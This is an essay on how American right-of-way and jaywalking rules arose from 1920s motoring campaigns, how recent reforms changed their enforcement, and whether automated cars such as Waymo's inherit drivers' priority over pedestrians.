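# Right of Way, Jaywalking and the Automated Car: How Driving Software Takes Over Contested Rules About Who Belongs in the Street

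## The claim and the concepts it rests on

Traffic law determines who must give way when a pedestrian and a car are heading for the same piece of road. In the United States, pedestrians generally go first at crosswalks and drivers go first everywhere else. Many states and cities also punish people for crossing in the wrong place, an offence known as jaywalking. Much of this law dates from the 1910s and 1920s, when motoring interests and city residents fought over who belonged in the street.

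Automated cars have reopened the dispute over who belongs in the street. An automated car is one whose software does all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped area and tolerable weather, and needs no human to take over. By July 2026, Waymo was running driverless taxis for the public in more than ten cities. Engineers who build these cars must translate the rules about crossing the street into a form that software can follow, so they have to choose, knowingly or not, how much of an old and disputed settlement to keep.

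Suppose a woman steps off the kerb mid-block, where there is no crosswalk, 15 metres ahead of an automated car travelling at 30 miles per hour. Different legal rules determine who had to yield, whether she committed an offence by crossing there, and whether the car was driven with reasonable care to avoid hitting her. The answer to one question does not settle the others, although calling her a "jaywalker" seems to answer all three.

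### Priority, the crossing offence and due care

The standard American text is the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model statute that states copy into their own law with changes. The committee that wrote it published its most recent edition in 2000 and suspended its work in 2008. The National Committee on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (NCUTCD) took over the chapter on the rules of the road. Its *2000 UVC Definitions and Chapter 11 (Rules of the Road)* (2021) gives the wording with the handful of amendments the NCUTCD had approved by then.

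Priority is the rule for who goes first. The code calls it right of way and defines it as one road user's right to proceed "in a lawful manner in preference to another". This preference applies only when the two are so close, and moving in such a way, that they risk colliding unless one lets the other pass. Priority therefore ranks two people at a particular moment, and the definition does not allow the one who ranks higher to run into the other.

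Who must yield depends on where the pedestrian crosses. Where no traffic signal is working, a driver must yield to a pedestrian in a crosswalk, slowing or stopping if need be, once the pedestrian is on the driver's half of the road or close enough to it to be in danger (section 11-502). At an intersection, the strip that would continue the sidewalk across the road counts as a crosswalk even if it is unpainted. Even at a crosswalk, a pedestrian may not suddenly leave the kerb into the path of a vehicle so close that it is an immediate hazard. A pedestrian crossing at any other point "shall yield the right of way to all vehicles upon the roadway" (section 11-503), so the woman in the example had to yield.

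One exception, in section 11-511, covers blind pedestrians. A driver must yield to a blind pedestrian who carries a visible white cane or walks with a guide dog, and the duty is not limited to particular places. If the woman had been carrying a white cane, the car would have had to yield to her at that spot in mid-block.

The model code's ban on mid-block crossing is narrower than most people suppose. It applies only between neighbouring intersections that both have working signals, where "pedestrians shall not cross at any place except in a marked crosswalk". If only one end of the block has signals, the woman may lawfully cross mid-block, provided she yields. The code itself gives rise to the confusion between this offence and the rules on priority. Section 11-102 makes it unlawful to fail to do anything the chapter requires, so a pedestrian who fails to yield breaks the law even on a block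 where crossing is legal.

Due care is the duty to use reasonable caution to avoid harming others. Under Section 11-504, each driver "shall exercise due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian", regardless of the chapter's other provisions. The driver must also sound the horn when necessary and take proper precautions on seeing a child or someone obviously confused, incapacitated or drunk. Because the section overrides the rest of the chapter, a driver who has the right of way must still brake for a person who should have yielded. The woman's failure to yield may cost her a fine, or part of her damages if she sues, but it does not remove the duty to avoid hitting her.

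States have kept this structure but changed the details. Illinois repeats the model wording almost exactly in the Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Crossing at other than crosswalks*. North Carolina combines the ban on crossing between signals and the driver's duty of care in one section, *GS 20-174* of the General Statutes, while West Virginia gives the duty its own section, the West Virginia Code's *Drivers to exercise due care*. California's priority rule is milder. Under the California Vehicle Code's *Section 21954* (2024), a pedestrian outside a crosswalk must yield only to vehicles "so near as to constitute an immediate hazard", so a distant car has no priority. The woman would still have to yield, because the car will reach her in a little over a second.

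Recent reforms show that the rules can be changed separately. According to the California Senate's *AB 2147 Analysis*, the sole purpose of the state's 2022 jaywalking law was to keep police from stopping pedestrians for certain infractions unless a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of collision. The law kept the pedestrian's duty to yield and the driver's duty of care. New York City went further by letting people cross any road except a limited-access highway at any point. The New York City Department of Transportation's *Notice of Adoption* (2025) also replaces most of the language about what pedestrians "shall" do with advice or cautions. A person outside a crosswalk still does "not have the right of way" and must yield to traffic that does, but failing to yield is no longer a violation. Drivers and pedestrians both still owe due care.

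New York thus abolished the crossing offence but left the rules of priority unchanged, at least on paper. Of the two, only priority matters for an automated car's software, which has to determine who goes first but does not write tickets.

### How driving software chooses a speed

Engineers commonly divide driving software into three jobs. AI Engineer (2025), in an account of a talk about Waymo's system, lists them as perception, which works out what is around the car now; prediction, which forecasts what will be there next; and planning, which selects turns, acceleration and steering. In the example, cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) detect a person on the kerb. The prediction module estimates where she will be over the next few seconds, and the planner uses that estimate to compare possible paths and speeds and choose one.

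The boundaries have blurred in current systems. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model with two front ends. A fast one fuses the sensor data, and a slower one, built on Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle in the road ahead. Both feed a component called the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectories. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, also shows one component producing both the forecasts of others and the driving actions. A separate onboard layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it.

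Engineers also don't write out by hand everything the software should attend to. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that one cannot just list a set of variables sufficient for good driving (*Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). The model learns from data its own way of representing each object.

All this makes it harder to identify the rule the car is following. It helps to look at the software's specification, which is the written or learned statement of what it should do, including its rules, penalties, assumptions and examples. Part of Waymo's specification is explicit. Its large training models are meant to produce action sequences that are "safe, comfortable, and compliant", and "compliant" covers traffic law. Other parts are set in training, where the software is rewarded or penalised for how it drives in simulation, and an evaluating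 model, the Critic, flags poor driving in the records of real trips. The examples the software learns from are also part of the specification. Vanhoucke's Waymo slides, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, describe learning from demonstrations as remembering what the expert did and copying it, and warn that a model which optimises an "incomplete or mis-specified objective" can become a safety hazard.

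Priority matters little once the woman is in the road, because due care then calls for full braking whoever ranks first. It matters more in the seconds before she steps out. To see why, suppose the software needs half a second after her first step to reach full braking, and the brakes then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Speed when she steps out | Distance needed to stop | Result at 15 metres |
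|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 19.5 m | Hits her at about 18 mph |
| 25 mph | 14.5 m | Stops half a metre short |
| 20 mph | 10.2 m | Stops with almost 5 metres to spare |

The deciding factor is whether the car had already slowed for a pedestrian standing at the kerb. At a crosswalk it would have, because she might step out and would be entitled to do so. Mid-block, the specification may treat her as someone who will wait.

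Brad Templeton, who had ridden in Google's early test cars, defended this difference after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In *On crosswalks and safety driver interventions for robocars*, Templeton (2018) wrote that automated cars try to know where the crosswalks are, partly because of the law and partly because pedestrians behave differently there. A person poised at a crosswalk is a signal to slow. If cars slowed for every person at the side of every road, traffic would crawl, and he argued that right-of-way rules exist to prevent this. He acknowledged that "there will be higher risk for those crossing outside of crosswalks." He also rejected the opposite extreme, a proposal that a car should always be able to stop for a bicycle appearing from behind a building, which he estimated would limit it to about 5 miles per hour on most streets.

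His defence mixes a legal reason with a factual one. If people in mid-block do wait more often, a car that predicts they will wait is accurate. But they wait partly because the law and a century of traffic have taught them to, so a car that predicts their behaviour accurately can preserve drivers' priority even if none of its code mentions it.

### The argument in four premises

The case against taking over the old rules runs as follows.

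1. The rules about who must yield and who may cross came out of a political contest that organised interests won.
2. The specifications of automated cars take those rules over.
3. Pedestrians therefore bear more risk than they would under a feasible alternative.
4. Building the rules into machines makes them harder to see and harder to change.

If all four premises hold, makers and regulators cannot treat drivers' priority as a plain fact about roads and must justify it to pedestrians. The closest published argument is in *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021), a study of British and American road rules that defends versions of every premise except the third.

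Tennant and colleagues hold that present traffic law is the product of lobbying on behalf of the car. Even if they are right, that doesn't make the law bad. Plenty of good rules have self-interested authors, and a rule that car clubs pushed through in the 1920s might still be the one that saves the most lives. But if a rule's origin was contested, we can't assume it reflects common sense or general consent just because it is old and everybody follows it.

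The law seems at first to settle whether software takes over the rules, because it requires the software to do so. California has long applied its traffic code to test cars. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018), the test driver is responsible for obeying the Vehicle Code whether or not the software is driving, except where safety requires otherwise. The law blog Inside Global Tech reports that since July 1, 2026, police in the state have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see an automated car commit an apparent violation, and that the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

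But while a car must yield where the pedestrian has priority, no rule obliges it to use its own priority. The closest rule in the model code bans driving so slowly as to impede the normal movement of traffic, with an exception for slowing that safe operation requires. A maker could probably have its cars slow down for anyone standing at the kerb without breaking the law. So where cars do use drivers' priority, their makers have either chosen that behaviour or copied it from human drivers.

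Copying is complicated because human drivers do not follow the law very closely. When the supplier Delphi sent a test car from San Francisco to New York in 2015, it kept to every speed limit and drew rude gestures from other drivers. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Automated Cars Need New Traffic Laws* quotes the Princeton engineer Alain Kornhauser as saying that driving laws "all sort of have a 'wink' associated with them". Some drivers wave pedestrians across in mid-block, and others speed up. Software trained on human driving inherits that mixture, so it could be kinder or harsher to pedestrians than the law is. Waymo relied heavily on human driving data in the past, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds the mileage in that data, so its software learns increasingly from its own driving, as graded by the Critic. What the Critic counts as poor driving may now matter more than what human drivers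 do.

The argument depends most on the claim about risk, which is also the claim people most often make without saying what the risk is being compared with.

Tennant and colleagues expect software to merge the many layers of road rules, make flexible rules rigid and make different places alike. One engineer they interviewed complained that courts often work out who is liable only after a crash. "You cannot work like this in a robotic car," he said. "Tell me in advance!" Fixing a rule in advance removes the room that drivers and pedestrians now have to improvise.

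A comment under Templeton's article gives an example of what that slack can do. For decades, people at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill walked out into traffic at one mid-block spot between the campus and the main shopping street, and drivers who knew the custom stopped for them. The spot is now a marked crosswalk. Another reader pointed out that transport departments consider how many people already cross at a spot when deciding where to put crosswalks. So pedestrians at Chapel Hill probably got the rule changed by breaking it, which they could do only because drivers stopped when they weren't required to.

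A fleet of cars that never gave way would have closed off that route, but one that learned the custom would have spread it faster than any human drivers could. Templeton made this point in his reply, noting that what a few cars learn about such a place is shared with the whole fleet. He also worried that a company that maps most of the unofficial crossings but misses one may be liable for the omission. So software can be technically easier to change than human habit, but the power to make the change moves from everyone who drives to the few firms that write the software. The fourth premise is persuasive only as a claim about that power.

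### Risk shift and its baselines

A risk shift is the extra risk that pedestrians bear under the rule in force compared with the risk they would bear under a stated alternative. As a formula:

risk shift = pedestrian risk under the present rule − pedestrian risk under the alternative

A positive result means that the present rule puts pedestrians in more danger than the alternative would. We can calculate the expression only after naming that alternative, and there are three candidates.

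Companies prefer to compare their cars with today's human drivers, and pedestrians fare much better with the cars in that comparison. Waymo reported on September 24, 2026 that in 270 million driverless miles across five metropolitan areas, its cars had been in 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have been. The figure covers pedestrians wherever they were walking or crossing. It shows whether pedestrians are better off with these cars than with the drivers they replace, but not whether the cars could be even safer under another rule of priority, because the cars and the human drivers differ in many ways but the rule is the same for both.

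That other question requires the second baseline, which is the same car under a pedestrian-priority rule. The sensors, reaction time and streets stay the same, and only the specification changes, so that the car must be ready to yield to a person in mid-block as it would at a crosswalk. The third premise needs this comparison because it isolates the effect of the rule. It is also the hardest comparison to observe, because somebody has to run the alternative on the road or in simulation. Whether the rule is "feasible" matters too. Slower traffic is a real drawback, and Templeton also expected that people who know a car will always yield may step out at will and block it. The duty to yield to blind pedestrians shows that the law can grant priority to a person in mid-block, but it covers too few people to show much about what would happen if everyone had priority.

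The remaining baseline is the historical rule of equal rights. Under common law, the body of rules that judges built up before legislatures wrote traffic codes, pedestrians and motorists had equal rights at crossings and neither could claim to go first. *Pedestrian and Crosswalks 50 State Chart* (2018), from the American law firm MWL, cites a Michigan case, *Bartlett v. Melzo* (1958), for the principle. Each party has to watch for the other, and a court asks afterwards whether both behaved reasonably. The rule shows that the law has not always given drivers priority, but it is a poor baseline for measuring risk because nobody has injury figures for modern cars under equal rights. A car's planning software also cannot apply "both should be careful" until someone adds a way to decide who moves first.

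Even with the baseline fixed, "more risk" can mean two things. The risk level is how likely pedestrians are to be hurt. The risk share is how much of the total harm falls on them. These invented figures for injuries in one city, over equal distances driven, show how the two can move in opposite directions.

| | Pedestrians | Others | Total | Pedestrians' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
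| Automated cars, present rule | 4 | 6 | 10 | 40% |
| Automated cars, pedestrian priority | 2 | 7 | 9 | 22% |

Moving from human drivers to automated cars under the present rule cuts the pedestrians' level of injuries by four fifths, from 20 to 4, and doubles their share. People will call this an injustice or a triumph depending on whether they look only at the share or only at the level. Compared with human drivers, there is no risk shift onto pedestrians, because fewer of them are hurt. Compared with the same cars under pedestrian priority, there is a risk shift of two injuries. But pedestrian priority injures one more of the other road users, perhaps because cars are hit from behind when they brake more often.

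Risk shift depends on the level of injuries, not on pedestrians' share of them. The share helps us judge whether a rule is fair, but it is a bad target by itself. If automated cars under the present rule injured 16 other people instead of 6, the pedestrians' share would drop back to 20% without making any pedestrian safer. The level is also flawed when it is measured as injuries per mile driven, as it usually is in car crash statistics. If people stop crossing a street because the cars never slow for them, injuries fall, but the rate doesn't include their loss of access to the street.

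Waymo's results do not follow the pattern in the invented table. Compared with human drivers, the company reported 82% fewer injury crashes of all kinds and 93% fewer involving pedestrians. Pedestrian crashes therefore make up a smaller share of the total, about two fifths of what it would be with human drivers. Since the largest American fleet shows no shift onto pedestrians in either sense against that baseline, the third premise depends on the comparison with the same car under a different rule.

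## How crossing the street became an offence

The first premise, that organised interests won a political contest over the street, rests mostly on the work of one historian, Peter Norton. In *Street Rivals* (2007), he argues that American cities could not rebuild their streets for cars until most people thought of streets as places for cars. Few people did in 1910. The change took about twenty years, and Norton attributes much of it to "motordom", as automotive interests called themselves.

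### Equal rights at ten miles an hour

Under the old common-law rule, pedestrians and drivers had equal rights in every part of the roadway, so city residents crossed the street wherever they liked, sold things from pushcarts and let their children play there. If a driver went faster than a horse and hurt somebody, most people held the driver alone responsible.

Low speeds made the equal-rights rule workable. In 1906 the median speed limit that states set for cities was 10 miles per hour, and Indiana, which started at 8, had only reached 10 by 1919. A driver who takes a second and a half to react, with brakes half as strong as those in the earlier example, needs just under 10 metres to stop at 10 miles per hour and about 46 at 30. A driver and a pedestrian who are each supposed to watch out for the other can usually avoid a collision at the lower speed but often can't at the higher one. Fast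 cars would therefore have made the rule harder to rely on, whatever anyone's politics.

For a long time the courts sided with pedestrians. A Chicago municipal judge ruled in 1913 that the streets belonged to the city, "not to the automobilists". Another Illinois judge later struck down a city's requirement that pedestrians cross at right angles or on crosswalks. The safety expert C. W. Price told the car industry in 1923 that juries almost always gave the pedestrian the benefit of the doubt and made the car's owner pay.

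The police also struggled to keep people out of the road. Bunk's *Peter Norton*, a page of excerpts on a history site, dates the first arrests of jaywalkers to Kansas City in 1912. By 1920 a safety expert there was reporting that women told the police to stand aside and in one case used their parasols on them, and the police relaxed enforcement. In New York, officers stopped arresting small boys for playing in the street because the arrests frightened the boys and angered their parents.

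### The Cincinnati vote

Traffic probably killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, by Norton's estimate, three or four times as many as in the decade before. In cities, about three in four of the dead were pedestrians. Half of these pedestrians were children under 16, according to *The Modern Moloch*, a 99% Invisible audio documentary that features Norton. Bereaved parents dedicated public monuments to children who had died in the street, and floats in safety parades depicted cars as demons.

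Many people concluded that cars should be slower. In Cincinnati in 1923, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for an ordinance that would have required every car to have a governor, a device to shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. The city's car trade ran a large and well-funded "vote no" campaign, and in November voters rejected the measure, by seven to one according to a headline in the *Cincinnati Enquirer*.

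That margin is hard to reconcile with the petition. If all 42,000 signers had voted yes, a seven-to-one defeat would have required 294,000 votes against, in a city of at most 420,000 people of all ages. Many signers must have stayed at home, been ineligible to vote or changed their minds, and the campaign may well have changed their minds. But a proposal that lost so badly was probably never as popular as its petition suggested, and the public did get to choose here between slower cars and the streets it had. Speed governors had more support among police chiefs. In a 1926 survey, 318 chiefs were in favour and 161 against, although the limits they suggested averaged 35 miles per hour.

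The industry had won, but the vote frightened it. In Norton's view, no other event did as much to persuade motordom that the car's claim to the city was insecure. Low speed limits and governors both followed from the belief that the car was the intruder, and as long as people held that belief, somebody would keep proposing restrictions.

### Ridicule and accident statistics

Some in the industry had seen this earlier. In 1920 Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned his colleagues that bad publicity over casualties could bring "almost unbearable restrictions". He wanted city people to accept that streets were for vehicles, and he asked for less attention to speeders and more to "Jay Walkers".

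A jay was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was somebody who did not know how to walk in a city. The word was in use by 1909, at first without a fixed meaning. In a Kansas City cartoon of 1911, it referred to people who got in the way of other pedestrians. When New York's police commissioner applied it in 1915 to anyone who crossed mid-block, the *New York Times* called it "a truly shocking name". Pedestrians had their own insult, "joy rider", for motorists who endangered them.

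During the safety weeks that cities held in the 1910s and early 1920s, millions of people learned the new meaning of "jaywalker". In Syracuse in 1913, a man in a Santa suit denounced careless pedestrians through a megaphone. In San Francisco in 1920, organisers pulled people into mock outdoor courtrooms and lectured them in front of a crowd. Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids, Michigan, handed out cards in 1921 explaining that cutting corners had been allowed when traffic was horse-drawn but was now dangerous. One Michigan couple collected about fifteen of the cards by crossing everywhere except at the crosswalks. In New York, a clown playing a jaywalker let a slow Model T bump into him repeatedly while the crowd laughed.

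The car industry supported a movement that already existed and pushed it towards blaming pedestrians. The Syracuse Santa appeared ten years before the Cincinnati vote, and by the mid-1910s police officers were calling people who ignored their signals jaywalkers. Local safety councils organised many of the campaigns, and some of their members wanted to restrict cars too.

The car industry's role in accident statistics was clearer. After Cincinnati, George Graham of the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented all the major car makers except Ford, proposed a central accident news service. Newspapers reported crashes on blank forms supplied by the chamber, which decided from the completed forms who was to blame and sent its statistics back to the papers to print. Graham had concluded before the first forms came in that "in a majority of automobile accidents the fault is with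 the pedestrian".

By November 1924 Bruce Cobb, the magistrate of New York City's traffic court, had noticed that it was "now the fashion" to blame 70 to 90 per cent of accidents on jaywalking, and he suspected a smokescreen. Norton searched five large newspapers and found the word or its variants in 119 articles in all years up to 1922, and in 124 in 1924 alone. The timing fits Cobb's suspicion but doesn't prove that the news service was responsible, since safety weeks were spreading the word in the same period. Norton also concedes in a footnote that he cannot firmly link car advertising to the editorial positions of two of the most car-friendly papers, and that the one in Los Angeles may simply have shared its readers' sympathies.

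### Los Angeles writes the rule

Los Angeles had already found that rules alone did not work. The police ordered people to walk in the roadway only when crossing it, and not to cross intersections diagonally. The Automobile Club of Southern California painted crossings at its own expense and put up signs prohibiting "jay walking", although the term was not in the traffic code. Most people ignored the orders and the signs.

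In 1922 the club and other groups with a stake in traffic formed a coalition called the Los Angeles Traffic Commission. The electric railways had representatives, but automotive interests dominated. The president, Paul Hoffman, was Studebaker's top salesman in the region. In July 1924 the commission hired Miller McClintock, a 29-year-old former English teacher who was finishing a doctorate in municipal government at Harvard. He drafted a traffic ordinance, which the city council approved in November and which took effect in January 1925.

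McClintock was replacing the common-law rule of equal rights in all parts of the roadway, which he told the press "must give way before the requirements of modern transportation".

On downtown streets, his ordinance confined pedestrians to the crosswalks and made them obey traffic signals, with fines for jaywalking. In return, pedestrians could stop oncoming drivers at crossings without signals by raising a hand. This right gained them little in practice. The *Los Angeles Times* observed that no pedestrian believed the cars would stop, so pedestrians didn't use the right and "nobody was hurt".

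E. B. Lefferts of the automobile club managed the public campaign. He and his allies persuaded the city to delay enforcement while they taught people the new rules, and in the final week every radio station in the city broadcast nightly talks on the subject. When enforcement began, police blew whistles at offenders and relied on onlookers' amusement to embarrass them. Whistling also carried less legal risk than arrests, which could bring the ordinance before a judge who still followed the common law. A pedestrian embarrassed into returning to the kerb had nothing to appeal. The police began serious enforcement only after months of this, and by the winter of 1925–26 they were arresting jaywalkers.

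Officials in other cities watched, and some tried to follow the same course. One was M. O. Eldridge, an executive of the American Automobile Association who became traffic director of Washington, D.C., in 1925. His deputy publicly objected that officials should protect people, not humiliate them. Police arrested 83 pedestrians that December, and 45 came to court. The judge found them all guilty, but he invented a "Careful Walkers' Club" and released them on condition that they join it.

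### From one city to the national codes

Lefferts promoted the Los Angeles method to the National Safety Council in 1927, and the 1925 ordinance became a model for other cities. Norton adds that automotive interests spread its techniques in the late 1920s with the backing of the US Department of Commerce. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, had set up a National Conference on Street and Highway Safety in 1924. The conference produced the Uniform Vehicle Code of 1926 as a model for state legislatures and the Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance of 1928 as a model for cities. Its sponsors included the automobile chamber and the American Automobile Association, but also railway, insurance and safety organisations, so motordom had to share the drafting more than it had in Los Angeles.

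The crossing offence and the rule about who must yield spread by partly different routes. City ordinances set many of the detailed rules for pedestrians, such as the duty to keep to crosswalks downtown. The 1926 model state code already required pedestrians to yield outside crosswalks in business and residence districts. States copied the code closely enough that its wording survives. In July 2026, the *Pedestrians* article of the Code of Virginia still described an unmarked crosswalk as a crossing within "the prolongation of the lateral boundary lines of the adjacent sidewalk", a phrase from the 1926 model.

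The history therefore supports the first premise more firmly for the crossing offence than for priority. An industry-led body commissioned the ordinance that made mid-block crossing punishable in downtown Los Angeles, and other cities copied it. McClintock also meant to end equal rights, but the state rule on who yields came from a broader conference. The offence also reached some places much later than "by 1930" suggests. Jaywalking became illegal in New York City only in 1958, according to CBS News' *Jaywalking officially legalized in New York City*.

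### Would it have happened anyway?

In a 1987 study of Los Angeles, Scott Bottles argued that "the public decided" to make driving easier as an alternative to mass transit. The growth in car registrations partly supports this view, since the number of cars in the United States rose from about 8 million in 1920 to about 23 million in 1929. Clay McShane gave more weight to an elite. In McShane's account, city planners and automotive groups found early on that they shared goals, because the planners saw the car as the basis of a better city than the crowded one they had.

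Both historians mainly explain how cars came to dominate urban transport, which doesn't settle who should yield to whom. A city full of car owners could still have kept a low speed limit or let people cross where they liked. But Bottles's argument does weaken the view that an industry imposed its will. Every new car owner stood to lose from slow streets, and Lefferts himself said that pedestrian control was easy to sell to a "motor-minded" population.

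The reviewer of Norton's later book for the journal *Isis* was convinced that "people acting within interest groups" had decided how Americans would use the car (review posted on the blog Automobile and American Life, 2009). The evidence for motordom's intentions is very good, because its leaders described them in speeches and trade journals. Motordom's effect is harder to measure. We don't know how many pedestrians gave up the roadway because a Boy Scout had embarrassed them, and how many did so because cars were killing their neighbours.

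The struggle also began before the 1920s. In the late nineteenth century, city governments let electric streetcars run down the main streets, where they too endangered pedestrians. And people didn't need publicity to make them fear cars. Parents taught their children to look both ways because a car could kill a child no matter who had the better right to the road. Norton accepts this, and remarks that the motorists' most persuasive claim to priority was the physical threat they posed.

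The new rules could also be justified on safety grounds. If people can't judge the speed of a car, keeping them to a few predictable crossings may save lives, and a *Chicago Tribune* headline of January 1926 credited Los Angeles with both cutting the motor toll and speeding up traffic. But slowing cars down would have addressed the same danger by restricting drivers instead, so the danger alone was not a reason to choose one remedy over the other.

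Britain offers a rough check on this account, because it had similar cars and motoring organisations but never created a general jaywalking offence. Pedestrians in Great Britain may cross almost any road at any point. Motorways are an exception, and it is an offence to disobey a police officer directing traffic. The Highway Code, the official guide to the rules of the road, advises people crossing away from a marked crossing to wait for a safe gap.

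Since January 2022 the Highway Code has also contained a hierarchy of road users. It puts pedestrians first, as the people most at risk in a collision, and gives those who can do the greatest harm the greatest responsibility to reduce danger. Under Rule H2, a driver turning at a junction should give way to people crossing or waiting to cross the road the driver is entering. Before 2022 that advice covered only people who had already started to cross. The rule is advice because it uses "should" rather than "must", the Code's word for a legal duty, but a court may take account of a driver's failure to follow it. The hierarchy does not give pedestrians priority when they cross in the middle of a block.

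So the crossing offence was a choice, and Britain, a comparable country, did without it. But British pedestrians also wait for gaps in fast traffic, without the threat of a fine, which suggests that American pedestrians would have come to wait for cars even if Lefferts had never bought radio time. The law could still have discouraged that habit, as the British revision now does at junctions, but in the 1920s American law reinforced it.

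### Repealing the punishment

American legislators have recently reconsidered the crossing offence, mainly because of whom the police stop for it. Kansas City, where those first arrests took place, removed jaywalking from its code in May 2021. Streetsblog California's *These U.S. Communities Are Making Safety Progress After Jaywalking Reform* (2022) describes the change as part of a wider effort against racially biased pretextual stops. In a pretextual stop, an officer uses a trivial violation as lawful grounds to stop someone and look for evidence of something else. The US Supreme Court approved the practice for drivers in *Whren v. United States* (1996), and it extends to pedestrians.

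Nevada also changed its law in 2021. According to Disability Rights California's *Racial Justice, Pedestrian Safety Fuel Jaywalking Debate*, jaywalking there had been a misdemeanour punishable by up to six months in jail and now carries only a civil penalty. Denver's council voted 10 to 3 to repeal the offence. Schmitt, in *The Movement to Decriminalize Walking Notching More Wins*, reports that Black pedestrians had received 41% of the city's jaywalking tickets over five years.

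Counts of jaywalking tickets and stops show large racial disparities. In Sacramento, police issued 233 tickets in 2016 and gave 111 of them to African Americans, who made up 15% of the population, according to a bill analysis for the California Assembly. That is about five times the rate for everyone else. According to the California Senate analysis of the state's 2022 reform, four large police agencies stopped Black residents for jaywalking at 3 to 4.3 times the rate of white residents between 2018 and 2020.

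The racial disparity is starker in New York. Planetizen's *Over 90 Percent of NYC Jaywalking Tickets Issued to Black and Latino* (2024) covers 463 summonses from 2023 for which the recipient's race was known. Black and Latino people, who make up 55% of the population, received 426 of them, so they were ticketed at roughly nine times the rate of other New Yorkers. In 2024 their share reached 93%, the highest on record, according to the New York City Council's *Decriminalizing Everyday Behavior*. Almost everybody in the city of more than 8 million jaywalks, but police wrote only 867 summonses that year.

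Comparing tickets with population doesn't by itself show police bias, because some groups may cross mid-block more often. Santos, Lutzker and Griswold (2026), in *Jaywalking in California*, think that street design probably drives the state's disparities in both crashes and stops. Wide roads with few crosswalks encourage people to cross mid-block, and neighbourhoods with little investment have more of them. If they are right, part of the gap in tickets reflects where people live. That doesn't make the offence seem any fairer, because it means people are fined for crossing where the street lacks a crosswalk.

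Street design is a less likely explanation in New York, where crosswalks are rarely far away. Police there did not use the offence consistently to protect pedestrians. The New York City Council compared summonses with crashes and found five precincts in the top quarter for jaywalking summonses and the bottom quarter for crashes involving pedestrians. In 2023, 30 of the city's 77 precincts issued no jaywalking summonses.

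Since the reforms responded to police stops, they changed what the police may do. The statutes show how little else they changed.

| | Punishment for crossing mid-block | Who yields mid-block |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, from 2021 | Crossing rule stays on the books, but police may not stop anyone for breaking it | No change |
| California, from 2023 | Police may stop a pedestrian only if there is an immediate danger of collision | No change: the pedestrian yields to vehicles close enough to be an immediate hazard |
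| New York City, from 2025 | Crossing is legal except on limited-access highways, and failing to yield is no violation | No change: the pedestrian yields |

Virginia's legislators kept the crossing rule word for word, as a comparison with Justia's *How and where pedestrians to cross highways* (2017) confirms. Pedestrians must still cross "wherever possible, only at intersections or marked crosswalks". The reform bans police from stopping people for breaking the rule, and courts may not admit evidence from such a stop even if the person consented to a search. The reform did not amend the separate section of the Code of Virginia that requires drivers to stop for pedestrians. That duty applies at crosswalks, and at intersections on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or less, but not elsewhere on the block.

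California's police also read their new law narrowly. The San Diego Police Department's *"Freedom to Walk Act" Updates to Vehicle Code* (2022), a training bulletin, tells officers that the act "does not legalize 'jaywalking'" and that they must be able to explain how a pedestrian they stopped was in immediate danger. The text that FindLaw lists as current on January 1, 2026, still includes the duty to yield.

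New York's reform went furthest in removing punishment. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 98* (2024) allows people to cross against the signal as well as mid-block, but it also writes drivers' priority into the city's administrative code. Marcelo (2024), in *Crossing against the light?*, reported for the Associated Press that the sponsor, Mercedes Narcisse, presented the law as an end to racial disparities in enforcement. She did not set out to change drivers' priority.

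Opponents of decriminalisation predicted more deaths. The city of Thousand Oaks told California's senators that crossing outside designated places was "reckless endangerment". Early results give the prediction little support. Streetsblog California reported that Virginia had a typical year for pedestrian deaths and injuries in 2021, when the national figures were especially bad. The New York City Council examined collisions in Denver and Virginia Beach and found no clear sign that decriminalisation had increased crashes involving pedestrians. But police in both cities had seldom enforced the rule before, so decriminalisation changed little in practice. Right of way also stayed the same, so their results don't show what would happen if drivers had to yield mid-block.

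### What a rule's origin can prove

Someone who accepts this history can still ask why it should matter now. Rejecting a rule because of who proposed it is an example of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its source. US seat belt laws show that a rule promoted out of self-interest can still do good. In 1984 the US transportation secretary told car makers that they would have to fit airbags or automatic seat belts unless states covering two thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. The makers lobbied hard for those laws to escape the requirement, and the laws have saved a great many lives.

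The objection is right that nothing Hoffman or McClintock did in 1924 can show that drivers' priority is a bad rule in 2026. The equal-rights rule was likewise a product of its time. Judges developed it for streets full of horses and carts, before there were motorists whose interests they could weigh, and nobody thinks that this settles the question in the motorists' favour.

When people defend the rule by its age, its origin matters because it shows whose interests its makers considered. A coalition led by automotive interests hired the man who wrote the Los Angeles ordinance. The industry's trade body decided who was at fault in the accident reports that newspapers printed. Children, who were half of the pedestrians killed in cities, had no vote and no seat on the commission. The rule may still be right, but its survival is weak evidence of that, and anyone who wants to keep it needs evidence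 from the present.

Later approval could repair the defect if a legislature free of motordom's influence reconsidered the rule and kept it. The rule would then no longer depend on what happened in 1925. New York's council looks like such a body, since most households in the city don't own a car, and it kept drivers' priority. But the recent debates were mostly about police stops. The California Assembly analysis does describe the early backlash against the car, including petitions for speed governors "across the country", although Norton documents a mass petition only in Cincinnati. That history served as an argument against ticketing pedestrians, and the bill that followed left their duty to yield unchanged.

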